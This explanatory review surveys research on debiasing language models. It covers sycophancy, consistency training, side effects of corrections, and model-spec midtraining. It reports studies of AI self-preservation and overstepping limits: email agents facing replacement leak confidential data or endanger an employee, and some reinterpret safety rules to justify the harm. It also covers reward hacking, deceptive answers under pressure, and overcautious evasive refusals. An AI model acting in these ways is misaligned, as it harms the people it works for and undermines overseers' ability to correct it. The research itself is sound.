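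In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning instead of training the model to match its earlier answers. They added claims about popular opinion, such as "90% of people choose X", to two-option questions, and the claims pointed to the correct option half the time. The model received a reward for each correct answer, a bonus for resisting a wrong claim, and a penalty for following a wrong claim or rejecting a right one.

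After training, the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from 66.2% to 80.8% on 246 validation questions without any cue. It also rose when the questions included appeals to authority, such as "Research shows X is correct", though the training had included none. Accuracy went from 60.5% to 74.0% when the appeal was wrong and from 69.5% to 89.4% when it was right. Unlike the models in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, this one didn't do worse with correct cues.

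But most of this is general improvement at answering the questions. A simple measure of a cue's influence is the gap in accuracy between when it points to the right answer and when it points to a wrong one. For authority, the gap grew from 9 points to 15, so the model was no less swayed. For irrelevant information it fell from 33 points to 8, and for the order of the options from 51 to 25. These two drops are better evidence of transfer, especially since order was the influence that consistency training had left unchanged in GPT-3.5. They don't show that reinforcement learning was necessary, because supervised fine-tuning on the same questions reduced both gaps at least as much.

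### Moving the cue

Gupta and colleagues also moved the suggestion to other places in the prompt. On Llama, matching activations removed over 90% of the response to wrong suggestions when they came before the question, as in training. That fell to 70% when they came just before the answer options, about 10% just after the options, and 7% at the end of the prompt. Response matching made the model more likely than before to follow a suggestion placed after the options. Matching answer rates was the exception and still removed about 60% of the response when the suggestion came at the end.

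Among suggestions that Llama had originally followed about equally often, matching activations removed 82% of the response to suggestions placed before the options, but only 17% of the response to those placed after. The gap therefore isn't explained by suggestions near the end being more persuasive to begin with. As long as the suggestion came before the options, most methods handled unfamiliar phrasings about as well as those from training. The fix is clearly brittle, because it often fails when the same words appear a few lines later, even though it still works when the wording changes.

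More varied training data can partly fix this. When the researchers placed each training suggestion at random in one of the four positions, response matching on Gemma removed 93% of the effect of suggestions at the end of the prompt, up from 18%. On Llama it removed 55% of that effect, but the share removed for suggestions before the question fell from 72% to 38%. Neither model became selective. Chua and colleagues had varied the position in their training data, so their fix was probably less sensitive to position.

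Later training weakened the fix as well. After a short round of fine-tuning on ordinary instructions, the Llama model trained to match activations followed the cue used in that training 43.4% of the time, up from 23.6%. The same fine-tuning raised the original Llama's rate from 55.5% to 69.9%, so most of the increase seems to be a general effect of this fine-tuning.

### The attention heads that carry the cue

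Attention heads are small components that move information from one part of the text to another. In an earlier paper, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026), the same three researchers report that a few heads carry several kinds of cue to the answer and that these heads already exist after pretraining. Later training changes when the model uses them and how strongly.

They then checked whether consistency training had removed this route, and found that the remaining errors still passed through it. When a trained model still followed a wrong cue, they replaced the activity of those few heads with their activity on the same question without the cue. This corrected 60 to 91% of the remaining errors, depending on the model and method. The same replacement had corrected 82% of errors in the original Gemma model and 65% in the original Llama model. Replacing the activity of random heads in the same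 layers corrected at most 12%.

To find out where the change had occurred, they copied attention weights from the trained model into the original one, a block of layers at a time. For the methods that match activations or attention, either of the two blocks before these heads reproduced roughly half to three-quarters of the improvement. The layers after the heads reproduced at most 8%. On Gemma, the heads that read the cue also paid about a fifth less attention to it on the questions that training had fixed. These methods seem to work partly by reducing what reaches the heads. (The copying test can't locate the change for answer-rate matching, which also alters other weights.)

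This could help explain why transfer occurs but is limited. If several cues share a route, weakening that route should reduce the bias from all of them. A change further upstream may affect only cues that resemble the trained one in form or position. *Many Biases, One Circuit* suggests that targeting the shared heads might reduce several biases at once. The remedy would still have to distinguish correct cues from wrong ones, which reducing the heads' attention to a cue doesn't do by itself.

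### Anchoring in a second dataset

All these experiments use cues in multiple-choice questions, and most of the cues point to one of the options. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, instead studied biases from the psychology literature. They simulated human raters who preferred a biased answer to a sound one three times out of four. A separate language model estimated how likely each preference was to reflect a bias, and training gave less weight to the preferences with higher estimates.

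Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral on 205 questions covering eight biases, including anchoring, and tested it on 100 anchoring questions from a different dataset. The trained model chose the sound answer 44.3% of the time, compared with 37.7% for the model without this training.

The improvement is statistically significant, but it is near transfer, because the training included anchoring and only the dataset was new. Each question offered two answers, and both models scored below the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison model had no fine-tuning, so some of the gain could come from practice with this kind of question.

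Another result from the same work is more informative about transfer between biases. The researchers trained one model on reweighted preferences covering 29 biases from the larger dataset, and another on the same preferences without reweighting. On the 21 biases that the judging model recognized more than 85% of the time, the reweighted model chose the sound answer over 80 percentage points more often. On the four that the judging model could barely recognize, the difference was at most one point, so learning to avoid the 21 biases brought little or no improvement on these four. However, the training data still favored biased answers on those four, so the model was being trained directly against any general lesson it might have drawn from the others.

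### A principle or a habit of ignoring text

Training a model against one bias can reduce others because the model has learned to weigh evidence or because it has learned to stick to the answer it would give from the question alone. The second habit explains most of these results. A model could improve on "Are you sure?" and the black squares by keeping that answer, without weighing any evidence. The same habit explains why correct suggestions lost as much influence as wrong ones, and why GPT-3.5 improved so little on answer order and reworded questions, where there was no extra text to disregard.

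Ignoring text helps less against arguments for a wrong option, because these arguments bear on the question and the model has to find the flaw in their reasoning. A model that had become better at judging evidence should have improved on them, but GPT-3.5 improved by only 11%, and response matching made Gemma and Llama worse.

These models were small or old, and most of Gupta and colleagues' tests allowed no written reasoning. A more capable model might learn a broader lesson from the same examples, but the little evidence on larger models is not encouraging. Gupta and colleagues cite an experiment by Tang and Khanna that trained two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models toward an equivalent target. The models became less likely to agree with a user who suggested the correct answer.

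Testing models with a correct suggestion that has real support, such as a relevant textbook passage, would distinguish between the two explanations better than any of these tests.

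## Side effects of targeted corrections in language models

A targeted correction can fix the intended fault and still make a model worse overall, by interfering with other behavior or by over-correcting, as when consistency training leads a model to stop using correct hints. A developer who measures only the targeted fault will miss both problems.

### Correcting one stereotype and measuring four

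Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, tested whether reducing one social bias in a language model affects others. They tried to reduce stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one at a time, using each of four techniques on ten models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. After each of these 160 interventions, they measured all four kinds of stereotype, for a total of 640 evaluations.

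Two of the techniques find a direction in the model's activations that separates phrases such as "He is" and "She is", then subtract it at either one layer or five as the model processes text. BiasEdit changes some of the model's weights. The last technique only adds an instruction to the prompt, for example to treat all genders equally.

The benchmark, StereoSet, supplies a sentence such as "My neighbor is Hispanic" and three continuations. One fits a stereotype (he doesn't speak English), one goes against it (he went to college and is a teacher), and one is irrelevant (dogs have funny tails). The coherence score L is the percentage of items on which the model finds at least one of the relevant continuations more probable than the irrelevant one. The stereotype score S is the percentage on which it finds the stereotype more probable than the alternative, so 50 is ideal. The combined score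 is

L × min(S, 100 − S) / 50

and it reaches 100 only for a fully coherent model with no preference either way.

The combined score for the targeted stereotype improved significantly in 33 of 160 interventions (20.6%). Of the 480 evaluations of untargeted stereotypes, 31.5% got significantly worse. Chand and colleagues conclude that models store ideas such as gender, religion and profession in overlapping ways, so changing one disturbs the others.

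General damage to the model could also produce much the same figures. Suppose a model starts with L = 90 and S = 60 on every kind of stereotype, for a combined score of 72. An edit aimed at gender halves the gender bias, to S = 55, but lowers coherence to L = 78 on every kind of stereotype. The gender score falls to 70.2, even though the edit reduced gender bias. The religion score falls to 62.4, which looks like interference, but the drop comes entirely from the loss of coherence, because the model is no more biased about religion than before.

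Several of the results fit this explanation. Coherence fell in seven of the ten models, and generally fell further in the smaller ones. Interventions aimed at race lowered the combined score for profession by 3.20 points on average, and interventions aimed at profession lowered it by 3.16. If the harm came from specific links between biases, the size of the drop would probably depend more on which bias was targeted.

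The techniques also often failed to reduce the bias they targeted. BiasEdit lowered the targeted stereotype score in 72.5% of runs, but the other three did so in 35 to 45%. Across all 160 runs, the score fell slightly less than half the time, about as often as it would with random changes. The prompt instruction was at a particular disadvantage because seven of the ten models were base models, which are not trained to follow instructions.

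Chand and colleagues report many cases in which the stereotype score alone, leaving coherence aside, improved for the targeted bias but worsened for others. Because the interventions were weak and the scores noisy, some of these cases will be due to chance. The religion test has only 78 items, so a single changed answer moves its stereotype score by 1.3 points, compared with 0.1 for race. A control that subtracted a random direction of the same size would have shown how much harm comes from disturbing the model at all.

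StereoSet has its own problems. Chand and colleagues acknowledge criticism of its grammar and of whether its stereotypes reflect real harms, and the neighbor in the example could easily be a teacher who doesn't speak English. The study gives good reason to measure more than the bias being corrected. It provides much weaker evidence that correcting one bias makes another worse, and little direct evidence about reasoning faults such as anchoring.

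### Teaching a procedure instead

Raj, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Debias It Yourself*, had better results with the same kind of bias. They adapted a program that psychologists use to help people break habits of prejudice, turning each of its five practices into a three-step procedure. In individuation, for example, the model focuses on the person instead of the group, gathers details about that person, and adjusts its first judgment accordingly.

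The researchers gave the models these procedures by putting a worked example in the prompt, by fine-tuning on 500 worked examples and 100 ordinary instructions, or by having the model use the procedure to revise its first answer. They also combined fine-tuning with each of the other two approaches. They tested these approaches on three models, with 8, 27 and 70 billion parameters, and compared them with eleven existing methods, including BiasEdit.

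Revision alone and revision after fine-tuning had the two best average ranks on every model. They also reduced bias on dimensions the teaching examples didn't cover, by as much as 14.8 percentage points, and mostly preserved accuracy on three reasoning benchmarks. Reducing a social bias therefore doesn't have to cause interference, at least in larger models that can follow a procedure.

Fine-tuning without revision gave smaller and less consistent improvements. Similarly, Gick and Holyoak found that many people could use the solution from the fortress story only after someone told them it was relevant. The revision step serves as such a reminder by having the model check its answer for a stereotype. The fine-tuning lasted only 90 steps, and more of it might have reduced the need for reminders.

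These procedures are more like general principles than case-by-case corrections, because each applies to any group. All five worked about equally well on the 8-billion-parameter model, so their shared approach of noticing an assumption and then doing something definite about it may matter more than the details of any one procedure. A similar procedure for reasoning might have the model state what its answer is based on, check whether that is evidence, and answer again.

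### One method with opposite effects on different faults

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026) gives clearer evidence that a correction can help with one fault and worsen another. Africa and Mani deliberately gave faults to open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, producing 108 faulty models. They then applied seven kinds of consistency training, which makes a model agree with itself across samples, formats or versions of a prompt.

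The training usually reduced reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in a test to score well without doing the task. The two most successful methods reduced it in 80% of runs. But all the methods increased sycophancy more often than they reduced it. Sycophancy fell in only 12 to 42% of runs, depending on the method.

Africa and Mani suggest that training a model to agree with itself tends to remove faults that vary from one sample to the next and entrench those that are stable. Each model in their experiment had only one fault, either reward hacking or sycophancy, so the results don't show one improving while the other worsens in the same model. But training a model with both could plausibly reduce reward hacking and increase sycophancy.

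To produce the sycophantic models, the researchers fine-tuned each one on arithmetic problems in which a user proposed an answer and the model confirmed it. The user's answer was always right, so the training examples gave the models no reason to check it. After training, the models confirmed wrong answers too.

### Resisting pressure by ignoring evidence

The evidence for over-correction is much stronger, because several experiments test a model's response to pressure separately from its response to evidence. *Resist and Update* (Yang and Yeung, 2026) gives a model clues of stated reliability about which of two answers is right, so the researchers can calculate the correct probability exactly. A user then disagrees, and whether that counts as evidence depends only on how reliable the prompt says the user is.

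After fine-tuning on examples of resisting pressure, a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 held its answer against mere pressure 100% of the time, up from 28%, even when the pressure was phrased in ways absent from training. But it also changed its answer for good evidence only 1% of the time, down from 88%. The model would still have received a perfect score for near transfer on a test that measured only resistance.

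The puzzles are artificial, but Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, found milder versions of the same problem with ordinary questions. They tested four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of questions, covering common misconceptions, trivia, fact-checking and mathematics. After the model answered, it received either pressure ("I think the answer is X. Are you sure?") or a reference note supporting the right answer. Sometimes the user presented the note's content as their own opinion.

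Training against pressure reduced unsupported changes of answer in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less likely to correct a mistake when shown at least one of the two forms of the note. These losses ranged from 1.2 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 3B on trivia with one form of the note, to 53.7 points, for Llama 3.1 8B on fact-checking. In the fact-checking case, the model gave in to pressure 32.9 points less often. On trivia, Llama 3.1 8B improved at both resisting pressure and correcting mistakes from the note.

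General damage can't explain the large loss on fact-checking, since that model's accuracy without any feedback fell by only about 7 points. Training against a fault can evidently also make it worse in a model that rarely shows it. Qwen3 8B gave in to pressure only 17% of the time before the training, and afterward it gave in more often on all four question sets, by 4.5 to 17.4 points.

Shapira and colleagues ran the kind of check missing from the work on stereotypes. In two open models, they set to zero the 1,000 weights, out of billions, that most supported deference to users' unsupported claims. Performance on reading, factual and coding tests barely changed. The models deferred less to users, including on new questions and under new kinds of pressure, but they also accepted fewer corrections from experts, textbooks and tools, even when the corrections were right. Here the side effect does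 seem to come from a link between the two behaviors. The edit had no consistent effect on two other forms of sycophancy, overpraising users' work and endorsing their moral views.

Prompts can have this side effect too. Shapira and colleagues added instructions against sycophancy to four leading models and two open ones. The instructions mentioned only the user, but they also made the models less likely to follow reliable sources. Across the leading models, the drop in sycophancy and the drop in following reliable sources had a correlation of 0.87.

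The damage can extend beyond corrections. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (Tang and Khanna, 2026) studies two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models that gave false answers under pressure. In one example, the model is told to keep the user happy, and the user is wrong about where Concorde was assembled. The model states the right place in its reasoning but then agrees with the user in its answer.

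Training the models to answer as if the pressure were absent removed nearly all of this behavior. But the pressure came in the system prompt, the instructions an operator places before a conversation, and the models also partly stopped following harmless instructions there. They got worse at keeping secrets they had been asked to keep, and they stopped mentioning the pressure in their reasoning. Tang and Khanna call this "context blindness". Measures of deception and ordinary tests of ability don't detect it.

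### Training on good and bad persuasion

If one-sided examples cause over-correction, the obvious remedy is to include examples of both sides. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues produced their examples by having two small models debate trivia questions. At each turn, the researchers generated several replies and preferred those that led to more correct answers later in the conversation. They balanced the preferred replies that resisted a wrong argument with those that accepted a right one.

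They then used preference optimization, which trains on pairs of replies and makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Training only on resistance had made their 70-billion-parameter model worse at both holding right answers and accepting corrections. The smaller models show a cleaner tradeoff:

| Model and training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction |
|---|---|---|
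| Mistral 7B, none | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| Mistral 7B, resistance only | 64.7% | 22.4% |
| Mistral 7B, both | 53.0% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, none | 27.1% | 59.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, resistance only | 54.7% | 19.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, both | 61.7% | 60.2% |

Training on both resistance and accepting corrections removed most of the over-correction, though Mistral lost some resistance and still accepted slightly fewer corrections than before. On a separate misinformation test, the 70-billion-parameter model adopted false claims 60.8% of the time without training, 15.1% after training on resistance alone and 22.7% after training on both. Training only on accepting corrections raised the rate to 85.8%.

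The researchers could also predict whether the 8-billion-parameter Llama would change its answer about 96% of the time, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the proposed one. How confident the other speaker sounded made no significant difference. So the model had learned to pick whichever answer it rated as more probable, which works well for trivia it has partly learned. This would probably work badly when a reliable source reports something the model could not have learned in training, such as yesterday's election result.

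A mix of examples can also fail if its labels ignore the thing that separates good persuasion from bad. Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Resist, Update, Reject*, trained Qwen2.5 7B to hold its answer against bare assertions and to change it when a source gave testimony. Whether the source was reliable played no part in the labels. They then tested three responses, with these results:

| Training | Resists bare pressure | Follows a reliable source | Rejects a source that is right half the time |
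|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 67% | 52% |
| None, but with the rule stated in the prompt | 23% | 75% | 57% |
| Resisting only | 68% | 0% | 85% |
| Resisting, with updating at weight 1 | 36% | 83% | 3% |
| Examples labeled by reliability | about 74% | 100% | 100% |

Giving more weight to the examples of updating made the model follow good and useless sources alike. The untrained model distinguished between them better than any model trained on this mix.

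The last row comes from training in which the right response depended on how reliable the source was. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the model gives its own answer a probability p of being right, and a source that is right with probability r disagrees. By Bayes' rule, the model should switch when r is greater than p. A source that is right 75% of the time should change an answer held with 70% confidence but not one held with 80%. Because the right response to the same source varies from question to question, the model can't succeed by memorizing which sources to trust.

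On a test of this rule, the trained model made the right decision 84% of the time, compared with 64% before training. Training only on the correct replies, without worse ones for comparison, resulted in 50%. The improvement carried over from decimals to percentages (81%), but not to wording such as "correct on about 3 of 4 comparable cases" (43%). The trained model also typically required about 0.1 more reliability than the rule does.

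This more careful correction also had a side effect. The researchers gave the model an independent audit of a source's accuracy, then had the source claim a different figure for itself. The untrained model sided with the audit 46% of the time, and the trained model 25%. The trained model had learned to use the number in the source's own testimony, so a source could fool it by lying about its record. Training on cases where audits and claims conflict might fix this, but that would be another case-by-case correction.

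Stating the rule in the prompt made the model slightly better at all three responses and made nothing worse, whereas the prompts that Shapira and colleagues tested made models more stubborn in general. This may be because Yang and Yeung's prompt covered pressure, good sources and bad ones, while the other prompts contained warnings only about the user. The stated rule also raised the share of correct decisions on the threshold test to 72%, while worked examples in the prompt lowered it to 46%. These are effects of prompts, and Yang and Yeung tested theirs on only one small model, so the comparison is only weak evidence about training on principles.

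Tang and Khanna's remedy for context blindness also preserves useful behavior that the correction could remove. Their target responses keep the model's honest answer but begin the reasoning with a short acknowledgment of the pressure and a decision to disregard it. They also train on harmless uses of the system prompt, such as formatting rules and secrets to keep. False answers under pressure fell from 50–67% to 1–2.5%, and the models followed harmless instructions about as well as before. Neither the acknowledgment nor the extra examples was enough alone. The acknowledgment resembles a small piece of principle training, since the model learns from it what to disregard and can still use the rest of the prompt.

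Yang and Yeung's earlier work offers a remedy that needs no training. They ran the model a second time on a version of the prompt with the pressure removed and the evidence left in, then copied the internal values that represent the answer into the original run. On ordinary multiple-choice questions, this reduced the rate at which three models gave in to pressure from 58–90% to zero. The models also accepted reliable corrections more often, 84% of the time instead of 62% in Qwen's case. But someone has to separate the pressure from the evidence first, which a model with good reasoning habits would do itself.

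### Several patches in one model

None of these studies directly tests whether patches interfere with one another. To do so, researchers would need to patch one model for several different reasoning faults, one at a time, and retest every fault after each patch.

Ma and colleagues also ran the closest experiment, training models to resist pressure and respond to evidence at the same time. Both abilities improved in 9 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. On fact-checking, Llama 3.1 8B gave in to pressure 26.4 points less often and corrected its answers slightly more often, but on mathematics it became 11.1 points more likely to give in. Qwen3 improved slightly at both abilities on just one of the four question sets. One correction makes a model less willing to change its answer and the other makes it more willing, so they are harder to combine than corrections for, say, anchoring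 and overconfidence.

Some evidence suggests that less opposed corrections can coexist. Horter and colleagues trained a model on preferences covering 29 biases at once, and it improved greatly on 21 of them. But they didn't compare it with models trained on one bias each, so it is unclear whether each correction would have worked better alone. Raj and colleagues tested five procedures that worked about as well together as separately, though all five target stereotyping.

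The order of corrections could also matter. Chand and colleagues propose correcting biases one after another, starting with those least connected to the rest, but they did not test this. A later correction may overwrite earlier ones simply because it is more recent. Tang and Khanna found that ten steps of hostile fine-tuning could undo most of their correction.

A developer could run the missing experiment on a small model with five patches, for example against being swayed by users' hints, anchoring, framing effects, sunk costs and overconfidence. They would train five models with one patch each, one with all five together, and several with the patches added in different orders. They would then test every model for all five faults, for general ability and for how it responds to valid corrections. For the last of these, Gupta and colleagues mention a benchmark by Debu Sinha that measures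 whether assistants accept valid corrections and reject wrong ones. Another model, trained for as long on ordinary text, would separate any harm caused by the patches from harm caused by the extra training. To compare patches fairly with general principles, the developer could also train a model on one broad principle, using the same number of examples.

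## Experiments that vary the written rules and reasons a model learns

The corrections described so far work mainly through cases. Other experiments keep the cases the same, or nearly the same, and change the accompanying text, for example by replacing a list of specific principles with a broad one or by adding reasons to rules. This is the most direct way to find out what a principle adds. However, these experiments measure conduct, stated wishes and the format of answers. None reports results for a reasoning error such as anchoring, so applying their findings to reasoning habits is an extrapolation.

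### One broad principle or twenty specific ones

Kundu, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic made an early comparison of this kind in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (2023). They used a language model to do grading that people would otherwise do. The model read a question, two possible replies and a written principle, and picked the reply that fit the principle better. The researchers then trained a preference model on many such choices. The preference model gives any reply a score, which can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning.

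The researchers wanted to discourage five traits: risk-seeking, and stated desires for power, self-preservation, self-replication and an identity of one's own. For one preference model, the judge used four specific principles per trait, twenty in all. For the other, it used nine principles that all amount to "do what's best for humanity", such as choosing the reply that someone who deeply loves humanity would prefer. The questions and replies were identical, so any difference between the two preference models came from the principles.

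On nine tests closely related to the five traits, the specific principles did slightly better on average. The general principle nearly matched them on some tests but did poorly on self-identity, where it led the preference model to favor the safer answer only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Kundu and colleagues suggest that an AI's claims to an identity are only loosely connected to the good of humanity. The general principle can't do much to correct such claims if the model doesn't connect them with it.

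The specific principles gave finer control over the faults they named, but the preference model trained on the general principle was better at identifying ordinary harmful replies, such as toxic or illegal suggestions, which neither kind of training had targeted. A version trained on the general principle with a wider range of questions even did better than a preference model trained on people's judgments of harm. Training on the specific principles also transferred to some extent, leading the preference model to disfavor expressions of narcissism and psychopathy, which those principles didn't name.

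The general principle worked only in the largest preference model, which had 175 billion parameters. Results improved sharply between 52 billion and 175 billion parameters. Newer models can do much more with fewer parameters, so the threshold probably depends on how well a model can work out what the principle implies rather than on size itself.

The general principle also caused over-correction. When Kundu and colleagues used it for reinforcement learning without any human judgments of helpfulness, the model became evasive after about 250 steps. Asked how it would protect something essential to its survival, it replied that it wasn't designed to give advice on complex ethical or strategic questions. Adding human judgments of helpfulness prevented this. The resulting model was nearly as harmless as one trained with principles that targeted harm specifically, but it still declined to express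 a view on almost any social or political question. The researchers warn that a model trained on a general principle may look robustly harmless and still fail in unpredictable ways, because the model has to interpret the principle itself.

### Teaching the reason before the examples

In that method, the model being trained never reads the principle and only receives scores from a grader. A developer can instead put the principle in the training text, and early evidence suggested that this affects how a model generalizes. In *Tell, don't show*, Meinke and Evans (2023) trained models on general statements that conflicted with the pattern in the training examples. The statements influenced the models' predictions in new cases even when the prompt didn't include them. Larger models responded somewhat more to the statements, but size mattered much less than it does on most practical tests.

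*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a training stage. After pretraining, the model reads a large and varied set of artificial documents that discuss its model spec, including the reasons behind it. It is then fine-tuned on conversations that show the intended behavior. The documents are meant to determine which lesson the model draws from those conversations.

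They illustrated this with fine-tuning conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could have that preference because cream cheese is cheap and easy to find, because it is American, or for no further reason. The preference alone doesn't determine which explanation is right, just as the same training examples fit both "ignore users' guesses" and "weigh guesses by their evidence."

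The researchers wrote one spec that explained the cheese preferences by affordability and another that explained them by a liking for American things. They trained one copy of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each spec, then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion. The copy trained on the pro-American documents endorsed more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. Training on the documents without the cheese conversations had a weaker effect.

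Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, repeated this experiment on six models and applied a stricter standard. Documents about American values might make a model more pro-American whatever it later learns about cheese. To show that the documents change what the cheese conversations teach, the effect of the documents has to be larger with the conversations than without them. If T is how strongly a model shows the value, the researchers calculated

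(T with both − T with cheese only) − (T with documents only − T with neither)

Suppose a model prefers the affordable option 40% of the time with neither kind of training, 45% with only the cheese conversations, 50% with only the documents, and 70% with both. The documents add 25 points when the conversations follow and 10 points when they don't, so the result is the difference, 0.15. If the documents added 10 points in both cases, the result would be zero.

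Baines and colleagues tested two values in each of six models. Six of the 12 results were clearly positive, one was borderline and five were indistinguishable from zero. Results were also inconsistent within models. Mistral's Nemo had the largest result for affordability (0.20) and almost none for America (0.01), whereas Llama had the largest for America (0.16) and a slightly negative one for affordability. Some of this inconsistency may be noise, because Baines and colleagues trained each version only once and had to reconstruct part of the method. The cheese result is real in some models, but a developer couldn't rely on it for any particular value.

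### Misconduct in a simulated workplace

Li and colleagues also tried the method on a more practical problem. In their tests, a model works as a company's email agent and learns from the messages that the company may replace it. It can prevent this by leaking confidential data or endangering an employee, though nobody asks it to do either.

The spec for this experiment explained why a fear of being shut down can distort judgment, and why reasoning that the end justifies the means is unreliable with as little information about a situation as a model usually has. It also drew on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Each fine-tuning example was a single exchange in which the assistant reasoned and replied as the spec recommended.

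| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5 32B | Misconduct, Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor these conversations | 68% | 54% |
| Conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then conversations | 5% | 7% |

Baines and colleagues ran their own tests of the released models and got similar figures after both kinds of training, 3% for Qwen2.5 and 11% for Qwen3. The documents help Qwen2.5 a lot, but for Qwen3 the conversations alone produce most of the improvement.

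The transfer is impressive because the training contained no email, tools or long tasks. But Li and colleagues wrote their spec about self-preservation and the protection of one's goals, which are exactly the motives that the tests provoke. So the experiment shows that explanations can help a model apply a lesson in an unfamiliar setting, but it provides much less evidence that they help with a fault the spec doesn't discuss.

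More fine-tuning can replace some of the explanation. Li and colleagues varied the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Models that had read the documents did better at every size. With the documents, Qwen2.5 needed about 40 times fewer conversations to reach the same rate of misconduct. Qwen3 needed about 10 times fewer if the conversations included written reasoning and 60 times fewer if they didn't. These ratios don't count the work of writing the documents and training on them. With the most conversations, Qwen3 reached almost zero misconduct with or without the documents, as long as the conversations included reasoning. The test was by then too easy to reveal any remaining difference, and a harder one might still have shown an advantage for models trained with the documents or for those trained without them.

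### Bare rules, rules with reasons, and more rules

Li and colleagues then ran the comparison most relevant to the disagreement between Anthropic and OpenAI over judgment and explicit rules. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first only stated each rule and what it required. The second added the values and reasons behind each rule. The third instead split each rule into many subrules, and was as long as the second. The Qwen models received the same amount of training text for each spec, both documents and conversations.

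Adding more rules and adding explanations each reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules, and the longer list of rules generalized better than the short one. These results count against the views that rules don't generalize and that explanations are too vague to constrain a model in new situations.

The researchers also read the models' reasoning and found a specific way in which the bare rules failed. Some models reinterpreted their own safety rules to justify harm. For example, a model might decide that a rule about protecting the company obliges it to stop the executive who plans to replace it. The rates of such misuse were:

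| Spec | Qwen2.5 32B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|
| Five rules | 20% | 6% |
| Five rules with many subrules | 12% | 2% |
| Five rules with reasons | 2% | 0% |

Reasons did better than subrules on both models, though by only two points on Qwen3. This is plausibly because a model can misread subrules too, but if it has learned what a rule is for, it has grounds to reject a reading that defeats that purpose.

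This misuse is the closest these experiments come to a reasoning error. A model that bends a rule to permit what it was already inclined to do is doing something like motivated reasoning, and a sycophantic model does something similar when it finds arguments for the user's answer. If reasons make a rule about confidential data harder to bend, they might also make it harder for a model to bend the rule "change an answer only for evidence" by treating a user's insistence as evidence. None of these experiments tested this.

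Subrules are also only a rough stand-in for case-by-case corrections. The model learns subrules together, as part of a written document that states the general rule above them, whereas corrections have no such document and developers usually add them one at a time.

### Rules that the examples leave out

A written principle can help with unlisted faults only if the model acts on parts of it that no example demonstrates. Baines and colleagues tested this in a fictional port where an AI clerk assigns trading runs to ships' crews. A Charter sets out who gets each run, based on things like skill and how long a crew has waited, and does not mention price.

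The midtraining documents covered all seven Charter clauses that can decide an assignment, but the fine-tuning examples required only five. Models learned those five almost perfectly, with or without the documents. On the other two, the documents raised the share of correct assignments from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with 110 billion parameters, and from 26% to 37% in Google's Gemma 3 27B. Many of the documents contained worked cases of specific assignments. The benefit shrank when the researchers replaced the worked cases for those two clauses with general descriptions of the practice.

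A second fictional setting gave a worse result. Baines and colleagues invented a version of the Python programming language with eight unusual rules, described all eight in documents, and then fine-tuned models on programs that used four of them. As training continued, models of every size followed the other four rules less often. When a problem called for one of those rules, the models usually wrote a workaround in more familiar code. Training on some rules in a set can evidently interfere with a model's use of the rest.

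These are harsh tests of a principle because the rules are arbitrary. Knowing that each line ends with two semicolons wouldn't help a programmer guess how the invented language multiplies matrices. The Charter's clauses are somewhat more coherent, but the instructions for writing the documents described a clerk who wanted to apply the Charter exactly, without giving a reason for each clause. The experiment is therefore closer to Li and colleagues' bare rules than to their rules with reasons, and their comparison would predict weak transfer. The principle "Hold each belief as strongly as the evidence supports" has an advantage over both fictional sets of rules because a model can use it to work out what to do in a case that no document mentions.

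### A few contrary examples

Baines and colleagues used the same port to test how firmly documents fix a model's motive. They trained some models on documents about clerks who follow the Charter and others on documents about clerks who maximize profit. All the models then received 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the Charter was also the cheapest, so the examples were consistent with both motives.

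In new cases where the Charter and profit conflicted, GLM-4.5-Air chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time after reading the Charter documents, and the cheapest crew 92% of the time after reading the profit documents. These first results support Li and colleagues. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favored the opposite motive. After this change, the model taught the Charter followed it 13% of the time, even though it had read 190 million tokens of documents, and the model taught to maximize profit did so 46% of the time.

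The documents' effect was harder to undo in Li and colleagues' workplace tests. Baines and colleagues found that misconduct by Qwen2.5 rose from 6% to 31% when 2% of the conversations were contrary, compared with 65% for a model trained on the same conversations without the documents. At 20% contrary conversations, the rate was 67%, as high as with no training at all. Qwen3 returned to its original rate only at 80%. The effect may be easier to undo in the port examples because choosing the cheapest crew is such a simple alternative. The workplace conversations also contained written reasoning, which the port examples lacked.

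Training examples that contradict a principle are likely to be a problem for reasoning habits. A model taught to "change an answer only for evidence" would also be trained on ordinary conversations, and people tend to rate agreeable replies more highly, as Shapira and colleagues point out. If even a small share of those conversations rewards the model for giving in to a user, it could cancel much of what the documents teach. A developer would have to find and remove such conversations or outweigh them with better ones, so teaching the principle would not remove the need to look for a particular fault.

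### Knowing a principle without acting on it

The Charter model that was given contrary examples usually chose profit, but in conversation it still described the Charter correctly and endorsed it about as often as before. A developer who only asked the model about its principles would not have noticed the change in its choices.

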